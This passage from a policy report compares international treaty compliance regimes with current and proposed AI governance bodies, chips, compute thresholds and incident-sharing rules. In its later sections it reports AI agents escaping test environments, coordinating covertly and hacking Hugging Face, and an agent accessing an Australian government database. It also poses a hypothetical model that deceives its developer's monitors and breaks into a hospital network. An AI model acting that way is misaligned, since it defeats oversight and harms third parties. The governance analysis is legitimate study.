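| Money laundering (FATF) | Governments | Anyone, once the report is out | Visits by experts from other governments | FATF members list a country; banks and governments react | Better laws; effect on crime unknown |
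| Bank accounts (Global Forum) | Banks, through tax authorities | The tax authority receiving the data | National supervision and peer review | Partner countries, which stop sending data | Less offshore evasion; the United States stays outside |
| Modified organisms (Biosafety Clearing-House) | Governments | Anyone | No inspections; a committee compares records | The parties, by public caution | Many entries missing |
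| Radio frequencies (ITU) | Governments, for operators | Governments and operators | Technical examination; queries about use | The Bureau and the Board, which cancel entries | Removes unused claims; cannot stop jamming |
| Aviation safety (ICAO) | Governments | Governments; the public sees scores | Audits | Other governments' aviation authorities | Thailand rebuilt its regulator; many states leave faults uncorrected |

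### Penalties inside and outside the organisation

Secretariats and their committees can take away only what the organisation itself provides. The ITU's Bureau cancels a satellite filing if nobody pays the invoice. The Global Forum lifted other countries' obligation to send bank data to Bulgaria after the 2019 hack, and the Egmont Group cut off Nigeria's financial intelligence unit. Such penalties are quick, and they usually work because the state joined to get the service.

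Penalties that withdraw a benefit fail when the state can do without it. Syria lost its vote at the OPCW and still did not produce a truthful declaration. If the ITU had suspended Starlink's frequencies, the satellites could have kept transmitting.

International organisations rely on others to impose heavier penalties. The IAEA can refer Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China hold vetoes. The FATF and ICAO avoid the veto by publishing a judgement and leaving banks or aviation authorities to act on it, which is how an ICAO red flag pushed Thailand into reform. But they cannot decide how severe the penalty will be. They also have little influence over a country that controls the market in question, which is why the United States can collect bank data under FATCA without sending as much back.

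### When a false report is likely to come out

Penalties can't deter false reports that nobody can detect. False reports are riskiest for a state when someone else holds a matching record. The OPCW can compare one country's declared exports with another's declared imports, and Portugal's tax authority can compare a Singapore bank's figures with the account holder's tax return. Physical traces, such as uranium particles on a workshop wall or xenon from an underground nuclear test, can also expose a false report.

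Without either kind of evidence, a report is only as reliable as the government that wrote it. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's rules on outbreaks, states score their own readiness each year. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (2025) describes these scores as open to manipulation. The WHO introduced evaluations with outside experts to correct for this, but they are voluntary and their use has remained limited.

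Comparing records also cannot expose an account or a factory that appears in none of them. Exiles, defectors and other insiders have often supplied the missing information, as they did with Natanz, Biopreparat and the false bomb warning in Belarus.

### What 224 studies found

Eight arrangements, most of them well known because people cite them as models, cannot show whether penalties generally change what states do. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues looked for a statistical answer in a study published in August 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman explains that the team worked for ten years, searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. It found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Only about 82 gave enough detail to pool, according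 to Poirier's interview in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and torture, so the team converted each result to a common unit, the z-statistic:

*z = estimated effect ÷ standard error*

If a study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 4%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, z is 2, just enough to pass the usual test for ruling out chance. A study with four times as much data would typically halve the standard error and so double z to 4, even if the treaty's effect were the same size. The pooled results therefore measure how clearly the effects of treaties can be distinguished from chance, and are much weaker evidence of how large those effects were.

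The counts below come from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, a press account of the study.

| Field | Treaties | With enforcement | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four fields |

Some treaties were associated with harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, point to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

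The team also compared four ways of holding states to account: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaint procedures and enforcement (specific sanctions, such as financial penalties or expulsion). Enforcement was the only one associated with better results outside trade and finance, where treaties worked with or without it.

Treaties from economic bodies such as the OECD and the WTO had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not, and larger forums seemed to do worse. Effects were strongest just after signing, much smaller at ratification, and undetected when a treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiation may change governments' behaviour more than the later legal duty does.

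### How far the enforcement result reaches

The finding on enforcement is weaker than it sounds because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, and both were environmental. If those two did better for some other reason, such as cheaper technology, their success would still have appeared in the analysis as an effect of enforcement. However, the team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that it planned to compare enforcement mechanisms in advance, so it did not simply pick out a striking result afterwards.

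The study provides very little evidence about inspectorates like the IAEA and the OPCW. It counted no security treaty with enforcement, but *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties* (Hovi and Skodvin, 2017) lists the Chemical Weapons Convention among the treaties that have it. Either the convention was not in the sample or the study used a narrower definition. The effects of security treaties are also hard to measure. Nearly every state belongs to the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which leaves few outsiders for comparison. Success means that something did not happen, and violators hide what they do. The lack of a measurable effect therefore does not show that a treaty has no effect. A study of treaties would also exclude the FATF, whose lists provide some of the best evidence that outside pressure works.

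In every field, states choose which treaties to join, and their reasons for joining may also explain their later behaviour. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how badly this selection problem can mislead researchers. They took 94 statistical models from 16 studies and added membership of the WTO or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), as a possible cause. Membership appeared to have a statistically significant effect on 34% of outcomes that had little or nothing to do with the WTO. Chance alone should produce about 5% at the usual significance threshold. Tests using membership of the treaty on trade in endangered species gave similarly high rates of false positives.

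That test casts doubt on some of the good results for trade. Two of the largest intended effects in the Hoffman study link GATT to less child labour and easier migration, neither of which is closely related to tariffs. Countries that joined may already have been opening up and getting richer. Selection could also explain the effect at signing, since governments often sign once they have decided to change policy.

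Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, but their evidence from two environmental treaties cannot support so broad a rule. The study does give good reason to doubt that publishing reports and setting up a monitoring committee will be enough.

### Help or punishment: an older dispute

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) starts from the assumption that states tend to keep their agreements. It gives three reasons. Officials save time by following established rules instead of reassessing every decision. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and need not sign bad ones. They also feel some obligation to obey the law. States seldom use military or economic sanctions to enforce treaties because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value.

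On this view, which critics named the "managerial" school, most breaches come from unclear treaty language, governments' lack of staff or money to comply, and social or economic changes beyond their control, rather than from deliberate choice. The remedies are better ways of settling disputes, more openness, and technical and financial help.

Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody can measure the overall level of compliance. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to average the violations and the compliance. They also acknowledged that complying with a treaty may not solve the problem it addresses. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and whale numbers collapsed.

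Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was usually high but disputed the explanation. They gave the example of a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. States likewise tend to choose treaties they can keep without much effort. The better measure is a treaty's "depth", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

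They made the argument precise with a model of two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Either can gain by cheating, and the other can retaliate by raising its own tariffs for a time. In simplified form, the agreement holds if

*G ≤ L × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)*

Here *G* is the gain from cheating for one period, *L* is the loss in each period of retaliation, and *n* is the number of those periods. The factor 0.95 makes later losses count for less. Two periods of retaliation can deter a gain of up to 1.85 times *L*, and permanent retaliation up to 19 times *L*.

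As the promised tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. In one example, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but in general deeper agreements need stronger penalties.

Their best practical case concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to more than thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, while a discharge in mid-ocean usually has no witness. Managerial writers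 stressed that the new rule made violations easier to see. Downs and colleagues pointed out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Easier inspection and the threat of detention arrived together, so it is impossible to separate their effects in this case, but few shipowners would have worried about a visible breach that carried no penalty.

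Downs and colleagues also conceded that, in their view, new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still defended enforcement because governments know how to use it, whereas nobody knows how to produce a helpful change in prices on demand.

### Testing both sides on the eight cases

The managerial account fits the Biosafety Clearing-House well. Posting a decision online is a very shallow obligation, so Downs and colleagues would expect good compliance, yet many records are missing. Several of the governments responsible lack staff, laws or money. Belize and Libya filed their overdue reports after receiving money as well as a caution. ICAO's auditors found similar shortages of qualified staff.

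Lack of capacity does not explain why Italy failed to stop its radio stations from causing interference in neighbouring countries, and training would not have persuaded Assad to declare his remaining chemical weapons. The Starlink case suggests that states may also exploit unclear wording to excuse breaches, since Norway used such wording as a defence.

Deeper changes generally came with a credible threat. Banks and governments gave up much of their secrecy about foreign accounts only after FATCA put the banks' American income at risk. The test ban has an excellent record among its signatories, none of which has openly tested since signing. But most of them never had a nuclear weapon to test, so theirs is the easy kind of compliance that Downs and colleagues described.

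Thailand needed both pressure from foreign regulators and help from British consultants. A government needs pressure if it is unwilling to comply and help if it is unable to. It is difficult to tell which is the case, because an unwilling government has good reason to claim that it lacks the money. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, similarly conclude that compliance improves more when treaties appeal both to states' self-interest and to what they regard as proper conduct.

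Few deep agreements include penalties, even if they need them. Drawing on five treaties and 14 interviews, mostly in Washington, Hovi and Skodvin argue that the United States supports enforcement when it expects this to change other countries' behaviour a great deal and its own very little. FATCA fits this description closely. The same logic would apply to any major power, and since treaty talks often run by consensus, one such country can keep penalties out. Enforcement is therefore hardest to agree on when it would constrain the most important states.

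### The Montreal Protocol: money, reports and trade limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combines help and punishment most fully of the eight arrangements. It controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Every UN member state has joined.

Each party must report its figures to the treaty's secretariat in Nairobi within nine months of the end of the year. The secretariat works out how much the country used from a simple sum:

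*Consumption = production + imports − exports*

A country that makes 500 tonnes, imports 100 and exports 250 is counted as consuming 350 tonnes. The full calculation weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone and leaves out quantities that companies destroy or convert into other products. The secretariat then compares the total with the country's limit for that year.

A committee of ten parties, two from each UN region, examines missing reports and apparent breaches. A government can also report itself if it expects to miss a target. The committee usually negotiates a plan with the country, including yearly targets, and recommends it to the meeting of the parties. The meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

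Poorer countries got about ten extra years to meet the early targets. Since 1991, richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a Multilateral Fund that covers the added cost of switching to other chemicals. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The grants give recipients a practical reason to keep their data in order.

The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Parties had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-parties and, later, stop selling to them. They also restricted imports from non-parties of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, a country that refused would have lost suppliers and customers. Every country eventually joined, so the threat was effective with little actual punishment.

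Russia faced trade restrictions and also received aid in the 1990s. In 1995 it warned that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties restricted its CFC exports and made outside funding depend on better reporting. Donors then paid Russia to close its CFC plants, which it had done by the end of 2000.

*Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental site Earth.Org, credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Downs and colleagues had classed it as a shallow treaty, citing economists who found that polluters were already prepared to make the early CFC cuts. That was a fair criticism of the 1987 text, which required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But the parties soon tightened this to a complete phase-out, and most of the cuts in developing countries came after Downs and colleagues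 published their 1996 article. Cheaper substitutes made the cuts easier, so the phase-out was not due to the treaty's machinery alone.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Every country was supposed to stop making CFC-11, once a common ingredient in foam insulation, by 2010, and reported production was close to zero by then. Leaks from old buildings and refrigerators continued but should have declined slowly. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012.

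They could tell from the air because sunlight destroys CFC-11 high in the atmosphere at a known rate:

*Emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air*

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of the gas and loses 2% of it a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the measured total falls by only 45,000 tonnes, someone must have released 55,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 30,000 tonnes the next year, emissions have risen to about 70,000 tonnes, whatever governments have reported. The real calculation also has to allow for winds that move the gas between layers of the atmosphere.

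Global measurements could not show which factories were using CFC-11. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published evidence that 18 Chinese companies were using it to make foam, partly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Few stations elsewhere could detect the rest.

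China's official figures may not have been a deliberate lie, since illegal producers do not report to the ministry that compiles them. Either way, the secretariat added up the figures correctly, but its total left out the illegal production. The committee had no inspectors to send, and the Multilateral Fund had already paid China to shut its CFC plants.

China denied that illegal production was large enough to explain the whole rise, but it inspected foam makers, closed illegal workshops and prosecuted some of the people responsible. The parties imposed no trade penalty. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. In a companion study, Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level.

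Publicity probably mattered more here than any formal procedure, and it worked on a government that could close the workshops and had little to gain from protecting them. But the emissions had continued for about five years before anyone announced them. Scientists detected them through air measurements that laboratories had been making for decades. Those measurements were not part of the treaty's reporting system, which did not require them for checking a country's figures.

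## Existing and proposed AI bodies measured against these cases

As of December 2026, no international body can inspect an AI developer. Governments have set up a scientific panel, a yearly conference, an organisation in Shanghai and a channel between Washington and Beijing. The OECD and the European Union also run reporting systems. The table compares these arrangements on the same five points as the older ones.

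| Arrangement | What is filed | Who can read it | Independent check | Who pays | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nothing compulsory | Anyone, once published | Panel members assess existing research | UN and donors | None |
| Shanghai organisation | No filing duty announced | Not announced | None announced | Not announced | None announced |
| US–China incident channel | Whatever either side raises | The two governments | None | Each government | None |
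| OECD incident monitor | Nothing; software collects news reports | Anyone | Depends on the journalists | OECD | None |
| OECD company reports | Voluntary answers to a questionnaire | Anyone | None | OECD | None |
| EU database of high-risk systems | Compulsory entries | Mostly public | National regulators | EU | Fines |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. The panel's 40 experts assess published evidence, much as the IPCC does for climate. They issued a preliminary report in July 2026. The first Dialogue met in Geneva the same month, with delegations from 163 countries (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026).

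Neither body can demand information from a company or a state. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel could explain that incident because it had become public, but it has no means of finding one that a developer keeps secret.

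The two bodies are unlikely to gain more powers soon. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create them, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review them only in 2027 or 2028. Members could pass a separate resolution at any time, but he called winning over the US government "an extremely uphill task".

### The organisation in Shanghai

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*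 (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported 38 founding members in November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement. The United States is not a member.

The founding agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service. Official accounts of the agreement do not mention a scale of dues, data that members must file, or penalties. Yicai, drawing on the state broadcaster, also reports that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development.

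WAICO's first priority is to help developing countries through training, joint research and better access to technology. It will also match countries that need AI with suppliers. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly ex-Soviet communications authorities, lists common technical standards and support for open-source software among WAICO's functions. The IAEA and the OPCW also attracted members by sharing peaceful technology, but they offer this help alongside inspections, and nothing announced in Shanghai resembles an inspection. If China provides most of the funding, WAICO will depend on one member more heavily than the OPCW depends on the United States.

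### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to set up a "communication mechanism" for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement gave few details. The leaders' summit produced no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

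The channel is closer to a military hotline than to a regulatory database. Neither government has said which incidents it must report or how quickly. The channel could still be more useful than a larger forum, because most of the companies building the strongest models are in these two countries.

Governments outside the US–China channel get nothing from it. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia is not part of the channel, so it would have to rely on OpenAI, its own investigators or its alliance with the United States to learn what happened.

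### OECD reports and the EU database

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news reports of harm from AI and sort them into a public database. Because it relies on news coverage, it can include incidents that governments and companies do not report, but it misses those that journalists do not cover. In February 2025 the OECD also published a common format for incident reports. Like the forms used by the Biosafety Clearing-House, the format is meant to make national records comparable, but it does not require anyone to report incidents.

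The same month, the OECD opened a reporting framework for companies that follow the G7's code of conduct on advanced AI. Companies answer a questionnaire on topics such as testing and security, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations filed in the first round, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody audits the answers, and a company that stops filing faces no penalty.

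The EU's AI Act contains the only compulsory filing system in the table. Before selling AI for a "high-risk" use, such as screening job applicants, a company must register it in an EU database, stating its purpose and the countries where it is on sale. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. National regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the registration duty for most uses from August of that year to December 2027, so nobody yet knows how complete the entries will be.

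The EU can impose fines because it has courts and regulators, which no treaty secretariat has. The EU's database records particular uses of AI rather than the general-purpose models those uses rely on. Developers of the largest models have to notify the European Commission separately.

### What Guterres, Washington and Beijing want

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, according to Xinhua's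 *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

These accounts of the plan mention no inspectorate, budget or penalty. The timetable is also very ambitious, given that WHO members needed four years to agree on the influenza framework, which covers one family of viruses. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to carry the plan out.

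Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in September Guterres argued that voluntary pauses in AI development would fail if they were isolated and nobody could verify them. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight caught up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, as did Elon Musk. A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals are doing the same, and no existing body can verify this.

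The United States rejects a global regulator and prefers arrangements it can control. At the Security Council's meeting on advanced AI on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Within days, Washington had agreed on the incident channel with China, and President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

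China presents itself as the defender of universal institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, submitted to a UN commission (China, 2025), calls for open and fair governance through dialogue and gives equal weight to development and security. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping described WAICO at its founding as an answer to the call of the Global South. The two powers differ less on inspections than their speeches suggest, since neither has offered to let foreign inspectors into its own laboratories.

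The Security Council veto is a serious obstacle to any plan that copies the IAEA's last step, which is to refer cases to the Council. The IAEA referred Iran, which has no veto there. An AI agency's most important cases would probably concern American or Chinese developers, and either government could veto any penalty.

Smaller countries want access to the technology itself. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. An agency that offered such access would give poorer countries a practical reason to join, as the IAEA does by helping with nuclear medicine.

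### Four institutions instead of one

Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), proposed dividing the work among separate bodies:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on about the technology's risks and benefits.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check that they did.
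- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and give poorer countries access to them.
- An AI Safety Project would give researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models, on the lines of CERN.

Ho and colleagues raised many of the objections themselves. Research on the risks of advanced AI was limited, so a commission might have little to agree on, and governments could politicise it. Standards might be out of date before states adopted them. Wider access to AI could spread dangerous abilities. A safety project might take researchers away from the companies where they were most useful, and those companies might refuse to share their models.

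The best argument for separate bodies is that one can fail without stopping the others. A dispute over inspections need not prevent scientists from publishing an assessment, and a research project can begin with a few willing countries. But governments can support the undemanding bodies and leave out the rest. By late 2026, the UN panel was doing much of the work proposed for the commission, and WAICO had promised to do some of the work proposed for the collaborative. Nobody had created the governance organisation, the only one of the four proposed bodies that might have told a powerful state it was breaking the rules.

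### Certifying countries and limiting trade

Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), start from aviation. Their proposed International AI Organization would audit governments and leave the inspection of companies to national regulators, as ICAO does with airlines. It would work in four steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for national regulation of civilian AI.
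2. The organisation's auditors check whether a country has such rules and enforces them.
3. If it does, the organisation certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of products that use AI from uncertified ones, and stop selling them specialised chips and other inputs.

Certification could require members to apply these trade limits. Each new member would then make staying out more expensive for the remaining non-members, as under the Montreal Protocol. A national regulator's inspectors would see the company's secrets, so foreign officials would not need to.

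The import limits would be hard to enforce at the border. A customs officer can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but not a car part designed with an uncertified AI system, and many AI services are delivered over the internet without passing through customs. Supporters can answer that the export limits are easier to apply, because few companies make advanced chips. Certified countries could also restrict online services directly by barring their firms from buying them.

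Critics may also argue that such limits would break world trade rules. Those rules allow exceptions for public safety and national security, and no country brought a formal trade dispute over the Montreal Protocol's restrictions. But AI is worth far more than CFCs were, so a government shut out of the market would have more reason to bring one.

ICAO's audits point to a third problem, which is that countries can pass rules without acting on them. An AI auditor might certify a country that has an excellent statute but whose regulator never applies it. The scheme also needs large markets to join. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to stop buying American AI services, which few of them could manage. Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI, so military systems would stay outside it even if every country joined.

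### An IAEA for AI, with chips as the reward

Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal keeps more of the nuclear model. Countries would first regulate the largest training runs at home by requiring risk assessments, advance approval and reports from data centres on how customers use their facilities. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without a certified system could not import advanced AI chips. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies develop the most advanced AI in a joint public-private project.

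This plan offers governments a stronger incentive to join than most treaties do. They would accept monitoring in exchange for chips, which they badly want and mostly cannot make.

China is the exception. It already faces American limits on chip exports and is building its own industry, so it would lose less each year by refusing. Smugglers have also brought controlled chips into China. Belfield's defenders can reply that a smuggler may move hundreds or thousands of chips, while the largest training runs need tens of thousands in one place with a reliable power supply. This reply weakens as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

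Fairness is a harder problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently favoured five countries, and resentment of their status has troubled the treaty ever since. A chip agreement would favour the United States and the few allies that supply the industry. The allied project would make this worse, because the states controlling access to chips would also be building the most powerful systems. Such an arrangement would be hard to reconcile with Mottley's demand that each country use AI on its own terms, unless the agency guaranteed a supply of chips to every certified country.

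### Does AI lack anything to count?

Several of the older arrangements work without a physical material to inspect. This weakens the objection, made by many critics of nuclear comparisons, that inspectors cannot weigh an AI model as they weigh uranium. Tax authorities, for example, can exchange data on bank accounts because banks must identify their customers and keep records. Cloud companies that rent out chips could do the same for AI, and the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that they identify their foreign customers. This approach fails when a developer owns its data centres, as several of the largest do, because the developer would be reporting on itself.

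A treaty could require states to declare any of four things:

| Unit | Can an outsider count it? | Who may hold a matching record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by serial number | Manufacturers, exporters, buyers | What the chips are doing |
| Training compute | Only as an estimate | Cloud companies, electricity suppliers | Capable models made efficiently |
| Models | No | Hosting platforms, customers | Secret and altered copies |
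| Incidents | Once someone notices | Victims | Near misses and unnoticed harm |

**Chips** are the closest thing to nuclear material. Each is a separate object, so there is none of the measurement error that troubles a plutonium plant. An agency could compare sales records with what it found in data centres. How much a discrepancy matters depends on a simple sum:

*Training operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds*

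An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip since 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. About 29,000 of them would need 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, a threshold used in California's AI law. If an agency registered 5 million such chips and could not find 1% of them, the missing 50,000 could reach the same total in 58 days. A 1% error would therefore be as serious for chips as it is for plutonium, and more serious with newer, faster chips. Even if the agency found every chip, it would still not know whether the owners were training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

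Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is closer to what regulators care about. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. California's law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Thresholds based on training compute can miss advanced models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10²⁶ operations. California's definition would miss those models, although the EU's would catch any that used more than 10²⁵. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high. An agency that relied on such estimates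 would usually have overestimated the compute.

Kaplan attributes most recent progress to better algorithms. If these cut the computing needed for a given ability sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the EU's threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but a developer can perform 10²⁴ operations with only about 290 H100s in 100 days, so the agency would then be monitoring universities and small firms. Regulators could also test what each model can do, but they would first have to know that it exists.

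Kaplan works for a company subject to these thresholds, and outsiders cannot confirm his figures. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tracking it can therefore help an agency decide which developers to examine, but a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

AI models would suit a public register like the Biosafety Clearing-House, with a code for each model. A foreign regulator could use it to look up who built a system and who had tested it. The register would be a poor check on secret development, because a digital fingerprint identifies only an exact file. Changing a single number in a model produces a different fingerprint, and developers can train a new model on an old one's answers.

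**Incidents** often leave records with the victim as well as the developer, so the evidence does not depend on the developer's honesty. Hugging Face and the Australian government, for example, could both examine their own systems. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested to Stokel-Walker that the UN could usefully detect incidents and share information about them. Detecting incidents comes too late to prevent an irreversible disaster. It would also overlook many near misses, which most countries fail to investigate properly even in aviation.

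### One incident under three sharing rules

Two American states have passed laws that require developers to report some AI incidents. Since January 2026, California has required reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to report within 72 hours. Neither law sets up an exchange with foreign governments. California's emergency services office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to.

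In a hypothetical case, a Californian developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its models has deceived the company's monitoring system and broken into a French hospital network the same day. The model was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the deception has clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe, and nobody is hurt or in immediate danger. The developer must report the incident to New York by 9 a.m. on 4 March and to California by 16 March. In this scenario, the US federal government has a national office for AI incidents, the state sends it the report at once, and the office needs one day to act.

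| Rule for sharing abroad | Who learns what | If New York's law applies | If only California's applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical: yearly declaration | An international secretariat gets a confidential report | By 31 March 2028 | By 31 March 2028 |
| Chemical: request for an explanation, made on 5 March | France gets an answer through the council | By 16 March | By 16 March, the day California's own deadline expires |
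| Financial: voluntary tip to one partner | The French AI office gets the details, but needs consent to pass them on | 5 March | 17 March |
| Aviation: joint investigation | France and the United States share a preliminary report; everyone can read the final one | 31 March, with 27 days to prepare; final report by 1 March 2028 | 31 March, with 15 days to prepare; final report by 1 March 2028 |

The chemical rule protects the developer's secrets best, but it helps the hospital least because France has to suspect an American model before it can ask about it. The financial rule is much faster, but the French office may have to wait for American permission before it warns the hospital. A German hospital with the same software would hear nothing unless the Americans thought to tell Germany too.

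Under the aviation rule, France would lead the investigation because the break-in happened there, and American experts would take part. Every hospital could eventually learn from the result. But an account of how a model got past its monitors could also help hackers, so the investigators would have to leave some details out. Crash investigators seldom face this problem. The IAEA's trafficking database offers a compromise, since it shares the details with all participating governments but not with the public.

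These rules would help only if the law required a report. California requires reports only for models above its computing threshold, so it would not require one for the same break-in by a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. It would probably not require one for the larger model either if that model had broken in without deceiving its developer, injuring anyone or causing a catastrophe.
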